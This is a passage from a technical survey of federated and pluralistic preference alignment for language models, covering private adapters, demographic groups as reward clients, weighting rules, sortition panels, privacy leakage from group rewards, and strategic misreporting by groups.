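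The theory adapts Jiang's convergence bound for federated DPO. Jiang and Sarkar replace the difference between the clients' gradients with the difference that remains after the adapters have adjusted, and add a term for adapters that have not finished training. They acknowledge that the remaining difference is guaranteed to be smaller only under certain conditions, such as when the adapters change the model in similar directions. Adapters in the attention layers also cannot remove conflicts elsewhere in the network. The proof reuses Jiang's, so it has the same unjustified step in the term for differences between clients.

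In the experiments, five clients with 120 pairs each trained DistilGPT-2. On pairs of Reddit answers, accuracy was about 80% with private adapters and 82% without them. On comparisons of chatbot replies, it was 95% with them and 92% without. Jiang and Sarkar measured accuracy on the training pairs, so a model could score well by memorising them. They also divided the pairs among clients at random, so the results cannot show whether private adapters help clients with conflicting preferences.

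A variational model infers a short list of numbers for each user from that user's choices and feeds the list into a shared reward model, so it needs no private weights. The preference predictor in the survey loop similarly takes a group's answers as input. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* identifies "posterior collapse" as the main obstacle to using this approach across clients. When a client has little data, the model can learn to infer the same list for every user. The list then has no effect on the reward model, which again averages out conflicts, such as that between helpfulness and harmlessness. The method's Gumbel-softmax prior, a smooth approximation to choosing one of several categories, is meant to keep different preferences distinct.

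### Routing answers to different evaluators

Lu and colleagues report that MoR, their method of routing each answer to one client's reward model, outperformed the federated methods they compared it with on three public sets of questions about images. But training produces only one policy, and the router has no information about who is asking.

One of their examples shows the limits of this approach. Two clients judge descriptions of the same driving scene. One prefers a full description, and the other prefers a short warning about hazards. The router's training links both preferred and rejected answers to the client that holds them. If both clients hold the same pair of answers, the labels link each answer equally to both clients, and the router has no basis for choosing between the clients.

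The router keeps learning while the policy trains, by trying different reward models and recording whether the training objective improved. It selects the reward model with the highest predicted feedback, but the printed formula sets feedback to 1 when the objective fails to improve and 0 when it improves. The error may be only in the paper, but if the code uses the same formula, this stage trains the router to prefer reward models that don't improve the objective.

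A system for demographic groups would more naturally route by user. It could keep one adapter per group and load the matching one for each conversation, if it knew the user's group.

### Choosing between one model and several

Whether separate models are worthwhile depends on how much the groups disagree and how much data each one has. In the earlier examples, sharing one model added 0.27 nats of loss per comparison when the groups picked A 90% and 20% of the time, but only 0.06 when they picked it 90% and 60% of the time. A separate model avoids this loss but has less data to learn from. Fitting d parameters to n comparisons adds about d/(2n) nats to the loss on new data, by a standard approximation. If we ignore the shared model's smaller estimation error, a separate model is worthwhile with more than about two comparisons per parameter in the 90%/20% case and more than about eight in the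 90%/60% case.

The approximation is crude for neural networks, but results from real annotators support the same conclusion. Even with about 4,250 comparisons per annotator on average, training an adapter on one annotator's data alone gave 54.6% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for adapting a shared FedAvg model. *FaST* (2025) studies users who supply only a few annotations each. Its best-performing method trains very few parameters, using high-level features that it discovers in the data. A demographic group can gather comparisons from many members, so a larger private part is more practical for a group than for a single user.

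There is limited evidence that separate models fit conflicting groups better. No experiment described here used demographic groups as clients, and only FedGD's synthetic benchmark had preferences known to conflict. That benchmark also makes the differences between clients unusually easy to learn.

Private adapters take little storage. In Jiang and Sarkar's experiments, a client's adapter has about 147,000 parameters, or 0.2% of DistilGPT-2. Adapters for all 60 American groups in OpinionQA would add about 11% to the model's size. Private heads take much more space. DistilGPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces, so each client's head in FedPDPO has around 39 million parameters, nearly half the size of the whole model.

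Training and testing require more resources than storage. If each of the 60 groups had its own policy, the server would generate 60 batches of answers at every step instead of one. Each group would still score only one batch, but developers would have to check 60 models for errors and harmful behaviour. Training one policy with the group's name in the prompt would avoid most of the duplication, but that policy would need real data from each group to avoid stereotyped answers like the one Durmus and colleagues obtained for Russia.

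Separate models can also differ where they should agree. A tax deadline does not depend on the reader's politics, and a developer may want the same limits on dangerous instructions for everyone. Jiang and Sarkar warn that private adapters, which the server cannot inspect, could contain harmful or biased preferences that averaging would have moderated. They recommend monitoring or regular audits, which would require some access to the adapters. Dong and colleagues argue that tests of personalisation should cover fairness and unintended effects as well as accuracy.

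Some disagreements call for a single answer. A city that uses a language model to draft its public guidance can publish only one version, so it needs a rule for combining preferences even if it trains several models. Tone, length and level of detail are easier to personalise, because one reader's version doesn't affect another's. It is less clear whether answers to contested political questions should be personalised. Separate models could represent each group's views more accurately, but each group might then see only what most of its members already believe.

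## Whether a demographic group is a sound unit of preference

Giving each group its own reward or its own model treats the group as the unit whose preferences count. The case for doing so has three premises: people in different groups prefer different answers, group membership accounts for much of the variation in preferences between people, and a group's average represents its members.

### Evidence that groups differ

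Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's responses to gender-related prompts. Each participant rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. The percentages come from a statistical model of the odds of a higher rating, so they probably describe differences in those odds rather than in the average rating.

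The team then trained models by DPO on each group's ratings, using equal numbers from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven base models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
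| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's and men's feedback.

Different ratings also do not always mean different preferences. If one group rates every response a point higher than another, both still prefer the same responses. Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower on it. These participants may have been more lenient, or GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect a standard of emotional awareness closer to that of the White participants.

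*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence because its participants rated competing answers to the same prompt. The study recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Chance may explain part of these shifts, since rankings based on random samples of 100 participants also varied a lot. People still differed when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, but that shows disagreement between individuals and not necessarily between groups.

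### How much group membership explains

The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether group membership helps predict which comments a person will call toxic. The model had a separate output layer for each of 5,002 American annotators. The researchers added a shared layer for each group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and compared this with a version that assigned people to groups at random. For women, the accuracy score was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with random groups. No difference in the study was statistically significant.

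That model had already learned from each annotator's own labels, so the test shows only that group membership adds little once those labels are known. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested their model on people whose labels it had never seen. They trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 annotations from 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. For new people, adding age, gender, race and education to the input barely improved predictions over using the text alone.

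Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much of the disagreement about the same text is associated with group membership. Across three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

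These figures don't rule out using groups as clients, because they are compatible with groups whose majorities want opposite things. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60% of one and 40% of the other prefer answer A. The variance between the group averages is 0.1² = 0.01 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so membership explains 4% of the variation. Two members of the same group agree 52% of the time, and two members of different groups agree 48% of the time. A survey of 1,000 people in each group would still detect the difference easily, because each share would have a standard error of only about 1.5 points.

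Wang and colleagues explain why demographic profiles can be more useful for predicting group averages than individual judgements. They model a person's judgement as the overall average for the text, plus a shift for the person's demographic profile, plus an individual remainder. Averaging over n people shrinks the variance of the remainder in proportion to 1/n but leaves the shift. Training models with annotators' profiles did not improve predictions of individual labels, but it reduced the mean squared error for group averages from 0.198 to about 0.18. Part of this improvement came from better estimates of the overall average, so not all of it is evidence of differences between groups.

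The preference predictor in the survey loop estimates group shares, so its inability to identify individual opinions is not a flaw in itself. But the data suggest that groups usually disagree less than in the earlier example, where they picked A 90% and 20% of the time. In that example, group membership would explain 49% of the variation in choices if the groups were the same size. Sharing one model would raise log loss by about 0.27 nats per comparison there, but by only about 0.02 if the groups picked A 60% and 40% of the time.

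Opinion surveys can divide groups more sharply. When surveyed, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians put a strong economy before a good democracy, so country would explain about 19% of the variation in an equal mix of the two. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found that demographics generally added little to predictions of people's ratings, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation was highly predictive. OpinionQA is one of the two datasets used in the tests of federated group rewards, so those tests used data unusually favourable to treating demographic groups as clients.

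Other low figures are easy to misread because they include variance between the items being rated, which rater traits cannot explain. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of harm ratings, demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance, but most of the variance lay between prompts. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) similarly attributes 92% of the variance in sexism labels to the tweets. The relevant variation for a group client is among answers to the same question.

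Demographic information also did poorly in a live test with chatbots. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to talk to several models without knowing which was which. Models given a participant's age, gender and employment status in the prompt were rated 52 out of 100 on average, compared with 59 for models given a summary of the person's preferences and 65 for a model fine-tuned on that person's earlier ratings. The prompted models wrote shorter replies, which accounts for much of their disadvantage.

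### Who speaks for a group

A group's average can be accurate and still describe few of its members well. Ali and colleagues measured how much the members of each group agreed on toxicity using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The values ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

When a group's members disagree, a policy trained only on the group's Bradley-Terry reward can exaggerate the majority's lead, as pooled training did in the earlier examples. Group clients were meant to solve this problem, but they can recreate it within a group. The survey loop avoids this because a group gives its highest reward to an answer that matches its whole distribution of opinions.

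How a client combines its members' judgements can matter more than which group they belong to. When Ali and colleagues trained on every individual rating, toxicity fell by 0.242. Averaging the ratings of each response gave almost the same reduction, 0.229, but taking the majority rating gave only 0.158. The gap of 0.084 between using every rating and using the majority rating is more than twice the difference between female and male feedback. Keeping only unanimous ratings reduced toxicity by 0.039, but this discarded most of the data, since raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses.

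Most people also belong to several groups. Suppose 100 people are split equally between two regions, and 80 belong to one religion and 20 to another. If the two regions and two religions act as four equally weighted clients, a member of the smaller religion has a weight of 0.25/50 + 0.25/20 = 0.0175. A member of the larger religion has a weight of 0.25/50 + 0.25/80 = 0.0081, less than half as much. This ratio results from the list of traits used to define the clients, without anyone having chosen it.

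Groups defined by one trait can also hide disagreement completely. If young women and older men prefer A, while older women and young men prefer B, then women, men, young people and older people can each split evenly. The data from all four clients would then show the same preferences. Traits interact in real data too. In *PluriHarms*, adding combinations of traits to the model raised the explained variance from 2.3% to 6.9%.

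Defining groups by combinations of traits quickly leaves too few people in each. Two genders, five age bands, five levels of education and six ethnic categories make 300 groups, so a sample of 1,095 would have fewer than four people per group on average. In *Beyond Demographics*, demographic traits helped mainly for annotators with a unique combination, because the combination identified the person.

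A deployed system would also need an organisation to run each group's client, deciding whom to ask and how to combine the replies. Srewa and colleagues describe the client as "representing its members' aggregated preferences", and in their simulations the Pew Research Center had already done the sampling. A government, a polling firm and a religious association could all offer to report for the same population and return different rewards. Accurate sampling would strengthen the polling firm's claim, but members might still object that they never authorised it to speak for them. In the follow-up to PRISM, participants gave methods that infer preferences passively, for instance from demographics, an acceptability rating of 52.5 out of 100, compared with 74.2 for methods that ask people directly.

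### How the choice of groups changes the result

If three groups have equal weights, each has one third of the total. Splitting one of them into two identical groups raises its members' combined share to one half, although nobody's opinion has changed. The minimum rule is unaffected by such a split because the lowest reward stays the same.

Splitting a group into identical groups can change which answer wins. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the average rule preferred C. Splitting Group 3 into two identical groups makes B and C tie at 0.8375, and splitting it into three makes B win with 0.83 against 0.82 for C. The adaptive rule in *APPA* has the same weakness. With past scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, duplicating Group 3 raises its total weight from 0.82 to 0.90.

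The minimum rule also depends on where group boundaries are drawn when the parts of a group differ. Suppose everyone in one half of a country chooses the first of three ordered options and everyone in the other half chooses the last. A policy that predicts (0.5, 0, 0.5) earns the maximum Wasserstein reward of 1 for the country as a whole, but only 0.5 for each half. In general, a merged group's Wasserstein or Jensen-Shannon reward is never below the size-weighted average of its parts' rewards. Drawing larger groups therefore tends to raise a policy's reward even if its answers stay the same.

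### Weighting groups, people or data

The server also has to decide how much weight to give each group. The table shows the same rewards under three sets of weights. It assumes that the groups make up 25%, 60% and 15% of the population and supply 10%, 20% and 70% of the data.

| Weights | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
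| Equal for every group | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.867 | C |
| By population | 25% | 60% | 15% | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.873 | A |
| By amount of data, as in FedAvg | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.765 | 0.815 | 0.795 | B |

Giving every group equal weight stops a large group from outvoting several small ones, but it gives people in small groups more influence than people in large ones and makes the result depend on how someone drew the group boundaries. Weighting groups by population counts every person equally. Under this scheme, splitting a group into identical parts leaves the result unchanged, because the parts' populations add up to the original. But a group with most of the population can decide almost everything.

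Larger samples give more reliable estimates, so weighting clients by the amount of data they have makes sense when they share the same preferences and differ only in noise. When their preferences conflict, this weighting gives the most influence to whichever group was easiest to survey.

Population shares can also guide how often a model gives each answer, instead of the weights in an average. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method that aligns the policy with opinions in proportion to how common they are in the population. If 60% of people preferred A and 40% preferred B, full proportionality would mean giving B 40% of the time instead of almost never. This suits a system that can vary its answers but does not help when every reader must receive the same text.

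### Individuals and discovered groups as clients

If every person is treated as a client, no one has to speak for a group, but one person supplies little data. In *PRISM-X*, the model fine-tuned with individual ratings was the favourite after the first response in 31.8% of trials, compared with 28.5% for a model trained on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants. The individual version led by only 1.46 points on a 100-point scale. Both did better than the original model, so most of the improvement came from training on participants' ratings, whether individual or pooled.

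Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the original data in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* and reached a similar result. People differed consistently in what they rewarded, especially in how much they liked long responses, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate these differences well. Personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the pooled data improved it by 1.11. Individual preferences may therefore be real but require too much data to learn one person at a time.

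Grouping people by their ratings is a compromise between using demographic groups and describing each person separately. Sorensen and colleagues used a language model to write short descriptions of people's values from their ratings, then assigned each person to the description that best predicted their other ratings. These clusters predicted new ratings better than the best demographic grouping of comparable size. On OpinionQA, two clusters kept 51% of the useful information in the ratings used to write the individual descriptions, and eight clusters worked about as well as a separate description for each person.

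Federated algorithms can find such groups without pooling the data, but a discovered group has no census count and no organisation to represent it, and its membership can change when new ratings arrive. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) learns a distribution of reward functions from disagreements, without using annotator identities or predefined groups. Developers would still need demographic data to check whether the resulting models serve groups such as older people or an ethnic minority badly. Demographic groups may therefore be more useful for auditing a model than for training it.

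### Representative panels

A citizens' assembly uses demographics to choose its members, but each member speaks only for themselves. This assumes much less about a demographic group than asking one client to report the group's opinion. Kirk and colleagues showed that a panel's composition still matters by having simulated panels choose a model for the American sample. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 White participants chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better but left non-White participants worse off.

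Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied sortition, the random selection of a representative panel, to the PRISM data. They set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The LEXIMIN algorithm then constructed a lottery over all panels of 145 raters that met the quotas, making the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

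The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. The Soft Panel method keeps everyone and minimises

(1/k) Σ π_i L_i(θ)

where k = 145 is the panel size, π_i is rater i's chance of selection, and L_i is the average DPO loss on that rater's comparisons. This equals the Hard Panel objective averaged over all possible draws. If a category should fill 29 seats but has only 50 raters in the pool, its members' average chance is 0.58, compared with 0.10 for the pool as a whole, so they count for more. Because L_i is an average, a person who made 100 comparisons has no more influence than one who made ten, if their chances of selection are equal.

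Sana and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in these ways and tested the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times. A model that came first every time would get a Borda score of 4.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
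| PRISM's representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all raters in 61.8% of pairwise comparisons, while the Soft Panel model did so in only 52.0%. The order was the same for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

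Better representation does not convincingly explain the Hard Panel's lead. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, yet the model trained on it beat the one trained on the American sample on principles written by Americans. The Hard and Soft objectives have the same expected value, so the large gap between them must come from the particular panel drawn or from how training behaves on a smaller dataset. With equal numbers of training steps, the Hard Panel model was trained on each comparison about 20 times and the full-data model on each one twice. Shorter training on the two small datasets did not change the models' ranking, but the paper reports no control model trained on data from 145 randomly chosen raters. The Soft Panel's small advantage is also ambiguous, because that method assigned weight by person, while the unweighted baseline counted each comparison equally.

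*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the ICML 2026 version, adds a second preference dataset and describes the benefit as "dataset-dependent". The Soft Panel is more competitive when selecting a panel means discarding much of the better data. The earlier version describes quotas as imperfect proxies for values. For example, meeting separate quotas for women and older people does not guarantee enough older women.

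A panel still needs a rule for combining its members' preferences. In a proof of concept with juries built from PRISM, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) finds that both the jury's composition and the voting rule can substantially change the outcome, particularly when jurors disagree. Even the best choice may not be most people's favorite. In PRISM's American sample, the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

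Panels would also be hard to fit into the group-scoring loop, which needs a reward for every answer in every batch. People could not rate answers that fast, so each member would need a preference predictor trained on a small number of their own choices. Pooling the members' choices to train a better predictor would again require deciding which people to group together.

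## What the groups' rewards reveal and how they can be manipulated

The scores a group returns carry information about its opinions. Srewa and colleagues describe APPA as "preserving the privacy guarantees of the federated setting", which here means only that the survey data stay with the group. APPA includes neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy, two stronger protections that federated systems can add. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server learn the sum of the clients' messages without seeing any single message. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the output reveals little about any one record.

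Secure sums and differential privacy can't replace each other. A secure sum hides which client sent what, but one person's answer can still change the sum noticeably. Differential privacy protects that person, but the output can still show what the group as a whole believes.

### Reading a group's opinions from its rewards

Suppose a question has three ordered options and a group's shares are (q₁, q₂, q₃). With the Wasserstein reward, the group's scores for two extreme answers are

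r(1, 0, 0) = 1 − (q₂ + 2q₃)/2

r(0, 1, 0) = (1 + q₂)/2

A group with the distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) returns scores of 0.35 and 0.65. The second score gives q₂ = 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3. Substituting this into the first equation gives q₃ = 1 − 0.15 − 0.35 = 0.5, which leaves 0.2 for q₁. The server now has the group's whole distribution. For K ordered options, K − 1 such answers are enough. The Jensen-Shannon reward is no safer, because the score for an answer that puts all its probability on one option depends only on the group's share for that option.

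Ordinary training may reveal less. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, Group 3's rewards of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 fit both its actual distribution of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and a different one, (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). To be sure of the full distribution, the server's operator would have to add the extreme answers to a batch, and the client could not tell them from answers the policy generated.

The recovered shares are the preference predictor's estimates. They vary a little because the client draws a new sample of its survey results as context each time, but the operator can average them over several requests. The operator can also ask about topics that the group's survey never covered.

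This hardly matters for a country in the Pew data, because anyone can look up the published shares, and one person's answer in a sample of 1,000 changes a Wasserstein reward by at most 0.001.

The privacy risk is greater for a small community. Suppose a client computes its rewards directly from the answers of 20 members. Shares of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) then correspond to four, six and ten people. If one member leaves and the two scores change from 0.35 and 0.65 to 0.368 and 0.658, the new counts are four, six and nine, so the person who left had chosen the last option. The community may also want to keep its overall opinion private. A religious minority might not want a government to know how many of its members distrust the police, even if nobody can identify those members.

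If the client is one person, a single score reveals which option that person chose, because the answer (1, 0, 0) earns 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on the choice.

In ordinary RLHF, the user's question can also reveal private information. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks a chatbot about early-onset Parkinson's disease. They therefore protect the question, the chatbot's answers and the user's choice between them, whereas much earlier work protects only the choice. In the survey loop, a pollster writes the questions, so protecting the respondents' answers is enough.

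### Hiding one group's scores in a sum

In a simple form of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its message and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel in the total. If three groups' rewards are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the server sees three meaningless numbers that add up to 2.55, and the average rule needs only this total.

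A secure sum of the rewards is not enough for APPA, because it would hide the past scores from which the server calculates each group's weight. The groups could do part of this calculation themselves. Each group would track its own past score h_g and compute exp((1 − h_g)/T). A secure sum of these numbers gives the denominator of the weights, which the server sends back. Each group then calculates its weight w_g and returns exp(w_g r_g) through another secure sum. The fairness index, (Σ r_g)²/(N Σ r_g²), requires only the sums of the rewards and of their squares. The combined reward would be the same as before, but the groups and server would have to communicate somewhat more.

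Jiang and colleagues write that no preference training pipeline yet includes secure aggregation, and they expect it to need new protocols for losses such as DPO's. Scores are easier to add up than model updates, but a sum offers little protection when there are few groups. If there are three clients, two of them can pool their information, subtract their own rewards from the total, and learn the third client's.

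### Limiting what the output reveals about one person

A computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs E,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, changing one record can make an outcome at most 1.65 times as likely. If someone releases several results from the same data, the simplest accounting rule adds their ε values. Further calculations on a private result do not weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as they do not use the original data again.

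These two facts make it wasteful to add noise to every reward. A group that scores 100 batches of 96 answers releases 9,600 numbers. To keep the total ε at 1 for a sample of 1,000 people, the simplest method would add noise of about 10 to rewards between 0 and 1. More careful accounting reduces the noise to about 0.5, which is still half the range.

A group could instead add noise once, to the survey shares that it gives the predictor as context. Rewards calculated from those noisy shares would cause no further privacy loss, though the predictor's own training would need separate protection. For ten questions, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a standard formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.02 per share for a sample of 1,000 people. For a group of 20, the standard deviation is 1.1, which makes the shares useless.

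Cho and Sun apply the same idea to RLHF. Other methods add noise while training the policy, whose gradients can be arbitrarily large when an answer is very unlikely. Limiting the size of those gradients, as differential privacy requires, distorts the training. Cho and Sun freeze the language model and use noisy training only for a single layer, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a reward and whose gradients have a known upper limit. The system then samples several answers from the unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest reward, with no further loss of privacy.

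Cho and Sun trained Gemma-2B models on 32,000 pairs of chatbot replies from HH-RLHF. On 8,000 other pairs, the private reward model picked the preferred reply 58.9% of the time with ε = 0.5 and 59.7% with ε = 2. Private versions of DPO and two-stage RLHF scored between 51.9% and 53.0%, but these figures are not directly comparable with the reward model's because they measure how often the trained policy gave the preferred reply a higher total probability, which depends heavily on a reply's length and on what the model favoured before training.

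Their theory suggests that privacy costs small groups more. With n comparisons and d features, the policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most of order

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

The first term is the ordinary error from limited data, and the second is the error added by privacy. For a group with a tenth of the data, the first term is ten times as large and the second is a hundred times as large. If we ignore constants and take ε = 0.1, privacy increases the ordinary error by 1% with 10,000 comparisons and doubles it with 100. The privacy noise would also make a worst-case rule more likely to follow an unreliable score.

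The guarantee also covers only one comparison at a time, but people usually supply many. The 145 raters on the sortition panel described earlier made about 40 comparisons each. For each rater, an ε of 0.5 per comparison adds up to an ε of about 20, which allows some outcomes to be hundreds of millions of times as likely with that person's data as without it. Someone who belongs to four client groups contributes to four reward models, so the privacy losses also add up across models.

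Cho and Sun trained one reward model on one dataset and left systems with several reward models or data holders to later work. Jiang and colleagues added privacy noise to federated DPO with five clients, but they used only a 16-million-parameter model and 120 pairs. The success rate rose and fell with no clear trend as they relaxed the privacy setting. With 60 test pairs, each rate has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the test can't measure how much the noise reduces performance.

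### Reporting low scores to gain influence

APPA gives groups a reason to lie, because it gives more weight to groups with low past scores. A group that keeps reporting an average 0.1 below the truth eventually multiplies its relative weight by about 2.7. One such batch lowers the group's past score by 0.02 and raises its relative weight by 22%.

Suppose three groups all have true rewards of 0.9 and one of them subtracts 0.2 from every reward it reports. The fairness index falls to 0.987, low enough to activate the adaptive weights, and the dishonest group's weight rises from 33% to 79%. The group loses nothing by lying, because subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves its ranking of the answers unchanged.

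Under the average rule, a group can't change the result by subtracting a constant from all its rewards, but it can by exaggerating its preferences. In the example with answers A, B and C, the average rule picks C, while Group 3 prefers B. If Group 3 reports 1 for B and 0 for the others, B wins. The minimum rule picks B, but Group 1 can change the result to C, which it prefers to B, by reporting 0.5 for B.

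The server can detect crude lies in the survey loop, because honest rewards must be consistent with some distribution. With three ordered options, the Wasserstein rewards for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) always add up to 1. If a group subtracts 0.2 from each, the total is 0.6. The server can therefore use the same extreme answers that reveal a group's opinions to test its honesty, but secure aggregation would prevent this test.

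A group could avoid detection by scoring every answer against the same invented distribution. This gains the group nothing under the average rule with the Wasserstein reward. Because that rule favours the median of the groups' cumulative shares, exaggerating a position changes nothing, and pretending to be on the other side of the median can only push the answer away from the group's own opinion. Honesty is therefore every group's best strategy if the number of groups is odd and the policy can reach the best answer to each question. APPA lacks this property, because an invented distribution far from the policy's answers lowers the group's past score and raises its weight.

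The server could check a country's scores more directly by comparing them with published surveys. Small communities rarely have such independent data, and they also have the most to lose from disclosure.

### Rules that make honesty the best strategy

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by lying, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximises average benefit is strategyproof. In the example for MaxMin-RLHF, answer a has 0.5 points of each of two qualities, while answer b has 0.75 points of the first and none of the second. Person 1 cares only about the first quality, and Person 2 gives each a weight of one half. Answer a is worth 0.5 to both people, while b is worth 0.75 to Person 1 and 0.375 to Person 2, so the algorithm picks a. If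 Person 1 claims to dislike the second quality as much as they like the first, a appears to be worth nothing to them. The algorithm then picks b, and Person 1 gets 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof method for k participants can produce a total benefit k times lower than the best policy. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof choice among three or more outcomes must always follow the same participant's wishes. Suppose each participant has a different favourite answer worth 1, and all of them share a second choice worth almost 1. The shared choice has a total benefit of nearly k, while one participant's favourite has a total of about 1. This result does not apply to the median in the survey loop because the groups' preferences have a special form, in which each group wants every cumulative share to be as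 close as possible to its own.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also use a median. Their method estimates how much weight each participant gives to each quality, takes the median weight for each, and allows for estimation error by planning for the worst plausible case. Assuming the policy can adjust each quality independently, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per participant.

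They also state that the policy approaches the one with the highest average benefit as the numbers of participants and comparisons grow, but this is not true in general. Suppose 60% of people give a quality a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so including the quality would raise the average benefit. The median is −0.1 however many people take part, so the policy avoids the quality. The proof relies on the median and the mean converging, which requires more symmetry than the paper assumes. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration, but it also ignores a minority's strong need, as in the earlier Pell Grants example.

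Other proposals, including one by Park and colleagues, use payments to make honesty worthwhile. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Payments could also favour the demographic groups that can best afford them.

### Defences that discard unusual clients

Defences against "Byzantine" clients, which may send the server anything, usually try to limit the effect of unusual messages. They include taking the median, dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging (the trimmed mean), and keeping only the update closest to its neighbours (Krum). *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), which analyses a method of this kind, acknowledges that filtering out outliers "may inadvertently discard minority perspectives".

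A community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation can send updates that look the same to the server. Jiang and colleagues, who give this example, know of no method for telling them apart. They suggest comparing updates with those of a few trusted clients, or excluding clients whose preferences are too far from a shared starting point. Both approaches require someone to decide how unusual an honest opinion may be.

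In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured which clients lose influence when none of them is attacking. In a heart disease dataset from four hospitals, the Swiss hospital had 6% of the training data and sent the most unusual updates. The robust methods that gave hospitals equal weight left it with 49% to 66% of an equal share of the influence. When Malkani weighted the median by the number of patients, the Swiss hospital had no influence. Accuracy at the worst-served hospital was then 58.8%, compared with 63.0% for FedAvg with the same weights.

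Large clients could lose influence too. Among six centres that supplied images of skin lesions, the largest sent unusual updates, and the unweighted median gave it about half of an equal share. Less influence did not always mean worse results. On the heart data, the unweighted median raised the worst-served hospital's accuracy from 66.6% to 69.8%. These defences penalise clients that send unusual updates, which may or may not be a minority. When demographic groups disagree, a minority with distinctive opinions may well be penalised.

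Dishonest clients can avoid looking unusual. *Fairis* (2026) points out that an attack on a model's fairness can keep its updates within the normal range, where distance-based defences won't detect it. In one of Malkani's tests, the attacker stayed within one standard deviation of the honest hospitals. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points of accuracy under the median but only 0.3 under plain averaging. The same could happen with rewards. If Groups 1, 2 and 3 have true average rewards of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 but Group 1 reports 0.85, an outlier filter would be more likely to remove Group 3, which is honest and worst served, than Group 1.

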